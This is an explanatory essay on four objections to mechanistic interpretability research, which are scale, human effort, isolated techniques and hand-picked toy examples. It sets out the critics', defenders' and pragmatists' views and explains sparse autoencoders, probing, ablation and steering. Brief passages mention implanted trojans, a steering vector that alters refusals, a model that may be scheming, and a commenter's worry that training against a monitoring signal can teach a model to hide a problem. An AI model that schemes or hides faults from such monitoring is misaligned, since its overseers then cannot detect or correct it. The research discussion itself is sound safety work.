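# Four objections to interpretability research: scale, human effort, isolated techniques and hand-picked toy examples

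## What interpretability research does and the four objections to it

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain why a trained neural network behaves as it does, here mainly by examining what happens inside it. It is needed because developers do not design the network's methods themselves. They choose an architecture, a body of data and a training procedure, and an automatic process then adjusts the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down how the finished network recognises a fish, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases the developers do not know how it works. The network may use a method they would not have wanted. Some image models identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, and an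 ordinary test on similar photographs would not reveal this.

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of over 300 works, defines an interpretability method broadly, as any process that describes a system's computations in terms a human can understand. Mechanistic interpretability is the more ambitious branch that tries to reverse-engineer the computation itself, and most of the present dispute is about this branch.

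### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network consists of units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total. In many networks a negative total becomes zero, a rule known as ReLU. Under this rule, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 passes on 2 if it receives 3 and 4, and 0 if it receives 1 and 4. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The number a neuron passes on is called its activation, and it depends on the input.

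Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer adds to this list, using attention heads to bring in information from other tokens and blocks of ordinary neurons to process the information already there. Because layers only add, the list at any depth equals the starting list plus all the additions so far, and researchers can ask which addition mattered.

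A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as an edge, a floppy ear or Korean text. Sometimes one neuron corresponds to one feature. More generally, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. For example, *Zoom In* traces how the image classifier InceptionV1 combines features for windows and wheels to detect a car. Circuits in transformers may also include attention heads or whole blocks.

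The idea that features are directions is a working assumption. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the most recent large survey, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature more loosely, as any geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and causally affects how the network expresses it. They cite a good deal of evidence that some features are not straight lines.

### The main methods

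Researchers can start from a component of a network and study what it does, or start from a concept and look for where the network represents it. Feature visualization takes the first approach. The researcher picks a neuron, and a program starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to increase the neuron's activation. The resulting image suggests what the neuron detects. A simpler alternative is to search a dataset for the images that activate the neuron most.

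Probing starts with a property and looks for it in the network's activations. The researcher collects examples that differ in that property (true and false sentences, say), runs them through the network, records the activations and trains a simple classifier to predict the property from them. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain the information, though the network may not use it. If it fails, the classifier may have been too simple to find the information, as Räuker and colleagues warn.

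Researchers have to interfere with a network to find out what it uses. Ablation removes a component's activation. If a neuron is the network's dog detector, ablating it should make the network worse at recognizing dogs. Patching replaces the activation with one recorded on another input. For example, while a model is completing a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is, a researcher can give one component the activation it had for the Colosseum. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that component carried information about the location. Both methods provide causal evidence, though the size of an effect can depend on the context and on what else the researcher has disturbed.

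A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour. They often find it by averaging the activations on each of two contrasting sets of prompts and taking the difference. Barez and colleagues describe one that pushes a language model towards or away from refusing requests, and add that its success does not show that it is the only way the model represents refusal.

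### Polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

Interpreting a network neuron by neuron is difficult because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues could find no common element to explain the combination. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to follow because a link between two neurons with five meanings each is effectively 25 links that nobody can examine separately.

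The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. Suppose a layer has only two units, whose activations may be positive or negative, and the network has to keep track of three properties of a text. It can give each property its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

- Korean text: (1, 0)
- web request: (−0.5, 0.87)
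- academic citation: (−0.5, −0.87)

Each unit now helps represent more than one feature, so both units look polysemantic. The arrangement still works as long as the three properties rarely occur together, because an activation along one of the arrows then has one likely interpretation.

Superposition cannot be the only cause of neurons with mixed meanings, however. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible, and the neurons still had mixed meanings. They explain why with an example that has four equally likely features, each followed by a different next word, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the model is certain of the word in that case and must guess among three words in the others, for an average loss of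 ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to pull overlapping features apart. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Bricken and colleagues applied it to language models at about the same time as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. In its standard form it consists of an encoder, a decoder and a training loss:

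```
z              = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)
reconstruction = W_d z + b_d
loss           = |x − reconstruction|² + λ · (sum of the entries of z)
```

x is the list of activations, and z is a list, usually much longer, with one number for each feature in the SAE's dictionary. The columns of the matrix W_d are the feature directions, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of them plus the constant b_d. Training also sets b_d and the other constant, b_e. The last term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Counting the active features would measure sparsity more directly, but a count changes in jumps, so the training procedure would have no slope to follow. Researchers usually fix the length of each column of W_d at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns, without making z any sparser.

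In the three-feature layer, the three directions can serve as both the columns of W_d and the rows of W_e, with b_e and b_d at zero and λ at 0.1. A web request of strength 2 produces the activations x = (−1, 1.73). Multiplying by W_e gives (−1, 2, −1), which ReLU turns into z = (0, 2, 0). One feature is active, the reconstruction is exact, and the loss is just the sparsity penalty, 0.2. The list (1, 3, 1) would reconstruct x equally well, because the three directions sum to zero, but its penalty is 0.5, so the loss favors (0, 2, 0).

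When a text is both Korean and a web request, each at strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0). Those are the right features at half their strength, with a squared error of 0.25. Overlapping features interfere when they occur together, even in this simple case.

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of its activations, and examined one SAE with 4,096 features closely. The features an SAE learns are unlabeled directions, so a person or another language model still has to look at the inputs that activate each one and decide what it means.

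### The lack of ground truth

Researchers have full access to the network when they check whether the name is right, so the difficulty lies elsewhere. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, the AI company's summary of the same work for general readers, notes that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate neurons, and test the response to any possible input. Neuroscientists can't do this with a brain.

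Researchers have no independent record of what a neuron does. When a classifier labels a photograph "dog", they can compare that output with the label a person gave the photograph, but there is no such label for a neuron. Someone who tested the cat-and-car neuron only on pictures of animals would call it a cat detector, and every further picture of an animal would seem to confirm this.

Careful researchers therefore gather many pieces of indirect evidence. Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. They synthesised images, collected real ones, drew artificial curves, rotated the inputs, read the incoming weights and checked which later neurons used the result. They also set the weights by hand to build their own curve detector, which behaved much like the original. They acknowledged that the neurons might still respond to something else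 in rare cases.

The same gap affects whole methods. In most of machine learning, a test score shows whether a method is working. Bricken and colleagues looked for an equivalent to guide their work on SAEs but found no satisfactory one. The usual substitute is faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. Researchers generally measure it by intervening on the parts named in the explanation and checking whether the output changes as predicted. But Barez and colleagues caution that a mechanism may pass this test and still be only one of several that jointly produce the behaviour.

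Some researchers avoid the problem by testing a tool on networks where they already know what it should find. They may train in a trojan, a hidden trigger that causes a chosen misbehaviour, and check whether the tool finds it. Or they may run the tool on a null model, such as an untrained network, where a sound method should find nothing meaningful.

Another way is to study something simple enough to understand completely. Toy models and toy tasks are easy to confuse. A toy model is a very small network that researchers train to study it, while a toy task is a simple, artificial task performed by a network of any size. A small transformer trained only on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) is a toy model performing a toy task. Sharkey and colleagues recall that this network used a strategy, based on Fourier transforms, that researchers understood only in retrospect. Researchers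 can also study a toy task in a realistic network, for example by examining only how a language model trained on ordinary text chooses between two names in a template sentence. The findings may still reveal little about how the network handles realistic tasks.

### The four objections

All four objections appear in the 2022 survey by Räuker and colleagues. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote it, raised them again in a 2023 forum post.

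1. Researchers often test their methods on small networks and simple tasks, and a method that cannot cope with large models has little direct practical value.
2. Explaining even very simple behaviour has in some cases taken experts many hours of meticulous work, which nobody could repeat across a large system.
3. Most studies examine one technique at a time, although researchers could combine almost any of them with others and might get better results.
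4. Papers tend to present a method's most successful applications, often in toy models, so readers cannot tell how it performs on an average case or a hard one.

Researchers have taken three positions on these objections. The critics want the field to judge its tools as engineers would, by whether they help people find and fix faults in real networks. The defenders reply that detailed understanding has to come first, and that small systems are the place to get it. The pragmatists don't require complete understanding and accept a partial account if it passes a useful test. That test is often a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real goal. Barez and colleagues find a related division in current safety research, between "ambitious" work that pursues a full causal account even if it takes vast resources and "pragmatic" work that goes straight to monitoring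 and steering models.

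## The critics' case: interpretability should be judged as engineering

The critics think interpretability research has produced few tools that help anyone find or fix a fault in a real network. Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, made this case most fully in a series of twelve forum posts. In the first, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023), he claims that interpretability research "is not very productive and may be on course to stay this way", and admits that he worded this to provoke. By then a database of interpretability papers had 5,199 entries, yet engineers rarely used the tools. Räuker and colleagues, including Casper, had already called the state of the field "largely unproductive" in a survey.

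In May 2023 Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, asked Casper why he emphasizes engineering so much. Casper answered that powerful AI systems may arrive soon, and people will then need tools that work. He also thought that most interpretability research in AI safety aimed at basic understanding, so more applied work would bring the field closer to a sensible balance. His third reason was that applications show whether the field is making progress, whereas someone who explores a network may not know if the findings matter until somebody uses them. This is the strongest of the three reasons, because it would still hold if powerful systems were decades away.

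### The dog neuron

Casper calls evaluation the central problem, because researchers have no ground truth and have never agreed on what to use instead. He judges an interpretation as an engineer would, by how useful it is.

Casper illustrates this with a neuron in an image classifier. A researcher runs feature visualization on it, thinks the resulting image looks like dogs, and concludes that it is a dog neuron. Casper accepts this only as a hypothesis. The researcher then passes photographs through the network and finds that the neuron responds more consistently to dogs than to other things. This is a real test because the hypothesis could have failed it, but a neuron that detects fur would also pass if most of the other photographs showed cars and buildings. Finally, the researcher ablates the neuron, and the network can no longer classify dogs, even in pictures unlike its training data,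 but does everything else as well as before. Casper is satisfied only after this last test, since removing a fur detector would probably have damaged the recognition of cats as well.

Ablation can fail to confirm a correct interpretation. Räuker and colleagues note that networks contain redundant neurons, so if two neurons both detect dogs, removing one may change very little.

Casper counts three kinds of result as useful. A tool can help someone predict how a network will behave on unfamiliar inputs, such as those containing a trojan's trigger. It can guide an edit that changes the network's behaviour as intended. It can also let engineers replace all or part of the network with something simpler. Casper wants the field to share benchmarks for these tasks, and he and his colleagues built one that measures how well various tools help people identify trojans.

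### Evaluation by intuition

Much published work stops well before the last step in the dog neuron example. Casper cites two proposed frameworks that evaluate explanations partly by "persuadability", or how satisfying people find them. He also criticises a 2022 experiment that compared networks by how easily people could form hypotheses about their neurons. That measure counts a wrong hypothesis as much as a right one.

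Putting a number on the result does not solve the problem. Researchers sometimes score a method on the same quantity its training optimised, which is like judging an SAE purely by its training loss. Each paper also tends to introduce its own measure, so researchers can pick one that makes their technique look good. Casper applies this criticism to a 2021 paper of his own, which tested ways of grouping neurons only on proxy measures.

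Intuition may also miss patterns that a network uses. Casper described to Filan a 2019 experiment in which researchers altered images very slightly, so that a classifier would mistake each one for a different class. They then relabelled every image with the mistaken class. Nearly all the labels now looked wrong to a person, yet a new network trained on these images still did meaningfully well on ordinary ones. The alterations must have contained patterns that help to predict the class but that people don't recognise. A researcher who explains a network by looking at pictures and naming what is in them would miss these patterns.

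To find out how common weak evaluation was, Casper searched the papers accepted in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for the word "interpretability" in the title. He found four:

- One measured how much individual training examples influence a type of generative network. It checked that each example strongly influenced itself, showed similar-looking examples side by side, and detected anomalies slightly better than chance would suggest.
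- One proposed a logical language for stating the properties of models. Its only experiments timed the checking of such statements on decision trees. Casper grants that its aims were theoretical.
- One made an image model faster by skipping redundant patches of the image, and asserted that the remaining patches gave an obviously better explanation of the model's decisions.
- One trained networks to produce cleaner saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that mattered to a decision. It compared the maps with a random baseline but not with earlier methods, and did not connect them to a practical use.

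Casper judged that none of the four papers had an evaluation that an engineer would find compelling. This result illustrates his complaint, but the complaint needs other support, because four papers are weak evidence about a literature of thousands. Even if half of all interpretability papers had sound evaluations, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that four drawn at random all lacked one. These four were not drawn at random. They came from one conference in one year, and none of them reverse-engineered a circuit, which is the kind of work he criticises most in later posts. Casper was also the only judge.

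Others had made this argument before him. Zachary Lipton wrote in 2016 that researchers' motives for interpretability were "diverse and discordant". In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim called for more rigorous evaluation, and Tim Miller observed that most work on explainable AI relied on researchers' own intuition about what makes a good explanation. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2018 that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable from the start. Maya Krishnan questioned in 2019 whether the word "interpretability" had a precise meaning when applied to algorithms.

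### Why simple tasks hide the hard step

The objections about toy examples, human effort and scale all come from one argument about how researchers explain a circuit. Researchers first have to guess what program the network is running, and then test the guess. In *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, Casper says the testing may not be so difficult. He is hopeful about causal scrubbing, a method from the research group Redwood that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the guess implies the swap should make no difference.

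Guessing is harder because it resembles program synthesis, which means automatically writing a program from a description or examples of what it should do. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. A language with ten instructions allows 1,000 programs of three steps and 10²⁰ programs of twenty. A researcher could instead try to translate the network's weights into a program, but programmers can only partly automate translation even between Python and Java, which people can read.

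On a simple task, a person can often think of a plausible program easily. In one of Casper's examples, researchers concluded that a network detects curves by first detecting edges and then assembling them, as most people would have guessed. The study succeeded only because a human expert used intuition for the step that nobody knows how to do on a hard problem. More experts would not help much if the method depends on the answer being easy to guess. Casper therefore argues that mechanistic interpretability can become very useful in practice only by generating hypotheses automatically. He adds that existing attempts to turn networks into programs automatically have not scaled well either.

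Casper also borrows Rudin's point that people don't need a neural network for a task if they can write a simple program for it. They use networks on problems that nobody can solve by hand, and he expects the dangerous failures of advanced systems to come from mechanisms that are just as hard to write down.

This argument is strong against small networks that do one simple thing, but there are two reasons to think it goes too far. First, a large language model that handles names in a sentence also does thousands of other things, so a short program for handling names couldn't replace it. Second, people can know how to solve a task without knowing how a network solves it. Modular addition is easy for people, but researchers understood the small transformer's method only in retrospect.

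Casper's best example of a toy task involves a real language model, OpenAI's early GPT-2 small. In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how it completes sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. They described the mechanism in three steps: find all the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Casper tried a different sentence, in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone. Bob and Charlie both appear twice, so the three steps would produce Alice, but GPT-2 small correctly answered Charlie. The researchers had restricted the task to sentences on which a simple rule works, so the rule does not explain the model's wider ability. This one counterexample shows that the explanation is incomplete, but not how often it fails.

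Casper also complains that researchers seldom explain in such papers why they chose the task. If they tried ten tasks and wrote up the one with a neat answer, readers would learn little about how the method did on the other nine.

### Selecting for the best case

The same worry applies to neurons and circuits. Suppose one method explains 5 per cent of neurons perfectly but gives nothing useful for the rest, while another explains 60 per cent adequately. In a layer of 500 neurons, the first method still yields 25 perfect explanations, more than enough for a paper. If researchers judge methods by such papers, they will prefer the first, although an engineer examining a faulty neuron would be better off with the second.

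A field that rewards good examples therefore overstates its results and, over time, selects methods that work well only in their best cases. Räuker and colleagues think it also favours methods suited to simple mechanisms, because simple mechanisms make the clearest examples. They propose that researchers test a method on neurons or tasks chosen at random, or by someone trying to make it fail, and say so if it works only in limited cases.

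Researchers who look for circuits have a lot of room for selection, because a large network contains an enormous number of possible subnetworks. Casper points to a 2020 result by Ramanujan and colleagues, who got networks with random weights to perform a task just by deleting some of the weights, without training the rest. So if a researcher prunes a trained network down to a small part that performs a task, that part may not be what performs the task in the full network. When a commenter asked why such a subnetwork shouldn't generalise to new inputs, Casper agreed that it might, but his point was that a subnetwork's behaviour in isolation does not establish its role in the full network.

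A lack of shared tests may also explain why researchers study techniques one at a time. Some methods make a network easier to interpret during training, while others analyse it afterwards, so Räuker and colleagues reason that almost any method of the first kind could be combined with almost any of the second. They compare interpretability with image classification in the 2010s, where progress came from combining new architectures, normalisation methods and other improvements. Researchers in that field shared a benchmark, ImageNet, and got credit for any combination that raised the score. Interpretability researchers have had no comparable benchmark, and a new technique makes a more attractive paper than a better combination of old ones.

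### Concessions and replies

Casper says researchers should play with toy models and try out new concepts, as engineers do all the time. But he objects to how much of the field's effort goes into such exploratory work, and he asks researchers to say when their work is exploratory and how it could plausibly lead to something practical. He told Filan that a shortage of tools was partly to be expected in a young field.

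He also praises several of the papers he criticises. He thinks the studies of curve detectors and modular addition left little room for doubt about how those networks work, and he commends the ablation tests of Wang and colleagues. But he complains that the researchers stopped there when they could have used their understanding to debug a model or implant a trojan. He lists things that other methods had already done, such as finding hundreds of attacks that fool a classifier by pasting one image onto another, and asks readers how impressed they would be if circuit researchers announced the same. He argues that readers who would be very impressed are holding circuit analysis to a lower standard than its competitors.

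In the comments under Casper's posts, Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood, suggested several reasons why a worthwhile research programme might not yet have produced useful tools. Researchers may have a clear plan that still lacks a component, they may have only a rough sense that the work must help somehow, or they may just enjoy it. The first case did not worry him, but he thought the second was very common and could lead people to allocate their effort badly. When Casper asked for an example of a clear plan, Neel Nanda offered the Anthropic team's work on superposition, which he said researchers have to solve before they can really understand circuits in language models. Nanda later described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* how his own team gave up ambitious reverse engineering for proxy tasks.

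A commenter on *EIS V* doubted that mechanistic interpretability must amount to program synthesis, and pointed out that toy problems have often led scientists to theories that solved real ones. Casper accepted this history but replied that toy problems in this field may be a different, easier kind of problem, since people can guess their answers, and that six years of work on circuits had shown no clear trend towards competitive tools. The two sides differ over how to weigh that record, which counts heavily against the research if one expects tools to arrive gradually but very little if one expects them to follow a theoretical breakthrough.

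Another reader thought that full automation was too high a bar, and that human labour need only grow much more slowly than the network. A network with a billion weights takes a thousand times as much work as one with a million if labour grows in proportion to size, but only 1.5 times as much if it grows with the logarithm of size. Räuker and colleagues similarly say that, ideally, machines should generate interpretations and people should screen them.

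### Repair or replacement

Casper wants to fix interpretability. He later co-wrote Sharkey and colleagues' survey of open problems, along with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Other critics would rather have researchers work on something else.

Rudin's alternative is to build models that people can understand without a separate explanation. This removes the problem of faithfulness, because the model is its own explanation, but it can reduce performance. Räuker and colleagues give the example of capsule networks, a more interpretable design that performed impressively on handwritten digits but, as of 2022, had not become competitive on anything harder than a standard set of small photographs. There is no interpretable substitute of this kind for a general-purpose language model.

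Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers), go further than Casper and argue that the goal itself is probably out of reach. They compare neural networks with the brain and with the weather, which meteorologists study without following every molecule. In such systems, very many weak interactions produce the overall behaviour. They also argue from compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can hold in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, at least a billion times less. If so short a description captured the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model in the first place.

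The compression argument works against a complete explanation that fits in a paragraph, but it does not rule out a long explanation that people consult piece by piece, or a short explanation of one behaviour. Hendrycks and Hiscott's answer is that summaries lose the rare cases, which are often where the risks lie. Partial explanations are therefore risky as a guarantee of safety, though they could still help someone find a particular fault.

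The critics also review the record and conclude that the returns from a decade of research have been "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear type of sentence until researchers switched to another dataset, where it responded to something else. Three months later, Potts (2025), a researcher in the field, gave nearly the opposite account in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, saying that technical innovation has been very fast and the number of success stories is rising quickly.

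Hendrycks and Hiscott would scale down mechanistic work in favour of representation engineering, which studies and alters patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing the circuits behind them. They report that it has made models more honest and more resistant to attack. Hendrycks has worked on this approach, so he is not a neutral judge of it. Representation engineering also examines a network's internals, and steering vectors belong to the same family of methods, so Hendrycks and Hiscott are arguing for one branch of interpretability over another.

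Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, asks instead whether success would make AI safer. He starts from Nanda's list of ways interpretability might help and disputes most of them. For example, a feature that looks like a gun might mean the model is dangerous, or only that it can recognise a gun. Segerie no longer considers interpretability a priority, though he still finds the research commendable.

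A commenter on Segerie's post strongly disagreed with this way of judging research, arguing that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone understood what it was. The commenter considered interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, but agreed with Segerie that people were probably giving it too much weight, judging by the number of junior researchers' projects devoted to it.

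## The defenders' case: detailed understanding of small systems comes first

The defenders think researchers don't yet know enough about neural networks to build the tools the critics want. They want to understand small parts of networks thoroughly first, and they expect useful tools to follow. *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay by Olah and colleagues, set out this programme and compared it with early cell biology, when microscopes gave scientists a new kind of object to study.

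In 1839 Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. Two of them survive more or less intact, while the third, that cells form in the way crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues think it is useful to state a strong claim even if it may fail, and they made three of their own:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks, and researchers can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also understand.
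3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. This is the universality hypothesis.

The third claim affects how useful the work would be. If it holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it on every new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to study a few important models one at a time and hope that developers stop changing them every year. In 2020 the evidence was a couple of simple kinds of feature found in several image classifiers, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal.

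Casper's complaint that circuit researchers find what anyone would have guessed fits curve detectors well, but not some other findings in *Zoom In*. The researchers were surprised by high-low frequency detectors and by how InceptionV1 recognises dog heads. High-low frequency detectors are neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other, apparently to find the edges of objects against a blurred background. For dog heads, the model has separate pathways for heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other, and later neurons that respond to either, rather than just detecting a jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The researchers worked these mechanisms out from images and weights, so forming a hypothesis may be easier than Casper supposes. But both mechanisms look simple once someone has described them, and Casper expects that dangerous mechanisms will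 not.

The comparison with biology shows that a qualitative result can start a science, but it supports less than it first seems to. Microscopes languished for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published his drawings in the 1660s, including the first picture of a cell. But Schwann made his claims about cells some 170 years after that, which should not reassure anyone who expects powerful AI soon. The essay's other examples, such as X-ray crystallography and DNA, are all successes, so nobody can estimate the chance of success from them.

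### The evidence for curve detectors

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) showed what thorough evidence for a feature looks like by studying a family of ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1. Most researchers accept that networks detect edges, but many doubt that they detect ears or faces. Curves lie in between, and they are easy to draw.

The statement "these neurons detect curves" contains several claims, which the researchers separated. Curves themselves make the neurons fire, rather than something that tends to accompany curves. The neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. They have no important second function. Together they cover every orientation. To test these claims, the researchers developed the arguments sketched in *Zoom In* and added others, often working on a single neuron called 3b:379:

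- **Feature visualization:** The synthesised images always showed curves, even when the researchers rewarded the program for producing varied images.
- **Real images:** The neuron fired in 11 per cent of cases. The strongest responses came from clear curves and the weaker ones from flat or misaligned curves.
- **Attribution:** Many of the images that excited the neuron most showed clocks. The researchers multiplied the previous layer's activations by the weights to see which parts of an image mattered, and found that the neuron was responding to the curves.
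- **Blind labelling:** Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. His categories matched different levels of activation.
- **Rotation:** As the researchers rotated an image, one neuron's response faded and that of the next neuron in the family grew.
- **Drawn shapes:** Artificial curves produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average. Angles produced weaker ones, which grew as the researchers rounded the corners.
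- **Weights:** At each point along the arc, the neuron has positive weights from earlier neurons that detect a curve running in the right direction, and negative weights from those that detect the opposite curve.
- **Reconstruction:** Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, compared neurons with hand-set weights to the originals, and the two responded similarly to artificial curves across a range of sizes and orientations.

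These tests are convincing together because they fail in different ways. Feature visualization shows only what excites a neuron most, and real images don't show whether the neuron is responding to a curve or to the object that contains it, such as a clock. Neuroscientists have also found related behaviour with their own methods. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* describes units that fit a model of how neurons in V4, a visual area of the brain, respond to curvature.

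The evidence is weakest for the claim that the neurons have no second function. Neuron 3b:379 usually fires only weakly, so the researchers measured how much of its total output came from curves, which gives strong responses more weight. For example, if a neuron fires at strength 1 on ninety images and at strength 30 on three, those three supply half its output. Clear and imperfect curves supplied 55 per cent of the output of 3b:379.

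Cammarata and colleagues blamed the rest on labelling errors and noisy images. Attribution revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed, partly because he had looked at so many curves that he began to see afterimages. The researchers also found that barely visible changes to a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations. Their explanation is plausible, but they were using their own tools to correct labels that were supposed to be an independent check.

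The researchers had expected the project to take a week, but it took months. It produced a prototype that traces curves in photographs, though they thought conventional algorithms would probably outperform it. Casper would treat that comparison as the real test, but the researchers considered the prototype a side project.

### Olah's defence of qualitative research

Much of this evidence comes from looking at pictures, which Casper distrusts. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn (2024) reply that a young science needs such evidence because its researchers don't yet know what to measure. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible explanations for the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear fusion, and a precise experiment to choose among them would not have helped.

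Summary statistics can also hide important differences. Anscombe's quartet consists of four small datasets that have the same averages, spread and correlation but look completely different when plotted. Olah and Jermyn describe a similar problem in their own team's work at Anthropic. The team tried a new penalty for training sparse autoencoders, and the summary statistics looked promising until the researchers inspected the features and found that the statistics were misleading. This supports Casper's criticism of convenient metrics, though Olah and Jermyn would respond by looking more closely at the features, while Casper would test them on a practical task.

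Defenders propose that researchers look for a "signal of structure", a pattern too complex and detailed to be noise or an artifact of the measuring instrument. Hooke's cells had it, and so do the weights between curve detectors. Such a pattern is real even if the researcher looked at hundreds of uninteresting examples first and reported only this one. Saliency maps often fail this test because their striking shapes may be the outlines of the original photograph.

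By the same rule, Casper is right to distrust circuits that researchers find by pruning, because the search itself may create the structure. Evidence of structure also doesn't settle what the structure means. Olah and Jermyn admit that people could argue over what the curve weights mean, and that researchers can very easily fool themselves with qualitative work.

### Gao's case for full understanding

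Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argues for trying to understand completely how neural networks work. He works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion. He compares current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values as it runs. Each value reveals little, and the programmer can draw the wrong conclusions from them. A proper debugger lets the programmer look inside the running program, which often exposes several false assumptions at once. Gao thinks being able to look inside a model in this way would matter most when two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, for example when the model may be scheming.

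His other reason is that future systems will probably differ greatly from today's, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working. This is a good reason to want understanding, but it doesn't show that anyone can achieve it.

Gao argues that progress on ambitious work can be measured, contrary to the common view. One test is to explain in words when each feature activates, predict the activations from those explanations, and replace the real activations in the model with the predictions. If the explanations are right, the model should perform as well as before. Another test is to apply causal scrubbing to a circuit and check that performance doesn't suffer. He says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest versions of such tests.

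Gao takes the zero as a sign that the tests are hard enough to guide research for years. However, researchers can't use a test to compare two methods if every method scores zero on it. They have to use weaker tests for that, and Casper's worry about convenient metrics applies to those. Gao answers that the field should reward rigour even when the result looks no more impressive than an earlier one.

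He does see progress on the weaker tests. The circuit Wang and colleagues found for choosing between names contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, more than 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team says it can explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in new models trained to have few connections.

One commenter called the goal unattainable because no person can hold all the detail of an AI system in mind, and because answering even one question with certainty requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The commenter saw little difference between the pragmatists and the defenders if the defenders would settle for a well-supported answer. Another commenter suggested a difference. A partial tool gives developers a warning signal, and if they train the model to stop setting it off, they may teach the model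 to hide the problem. Deeper understanding might let them fix the cause. This commenter thought "promising" should mean that the work could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Gao himself concedes that full understanding may be impossible.

### Explanatory optimism

Whether detailed understanding is possible depends on what networks learn. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) assume that a network that performs well on new inputs contains an explanation of its own behaviour. On this view, the world has regularities, the training data reflect them, and the network does well on unseen cases because it has captured some of them.

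On this view, an explanation should match the network's steps as well as its answers. For example, the small transformer that does modular addition uses Fourier transforms. An explanation that said it counts round a clock face would give the right outputs but the wrong steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer match the real ones, for inputs of a given kind.

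This goal makes sense only if people can understand the steps. A network may use concepts that people don't have, and people could learn some of these with effort. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ones nobody could learn "alien concepts". Their strong principle of explanatory optimism is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligent system, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. The weak principle is the same claim about most of the system's important behaviour. Both apply only to systems within some class of complexity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. They don't argue that either principle is true, but say that researchers should reconsider the project if someone refutes the weak one.

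Some findings favour the weak principle. *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Eric Ho of the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that researchers can recover a species' place on the tree of life from a genomics model's activations. It also cites work showing that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. Goodfire has a commercial interest in such optimism. A more general problem is that researchers publish structures they recognise, and an alien concept would look to them like noise or a polysemantic neuron. A familiar concept can also be mistaken for polysemanticity. According to the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Cammarata argued in 2026 that InceptionV1's famous cat-and-car neuron really detects V-shapes.

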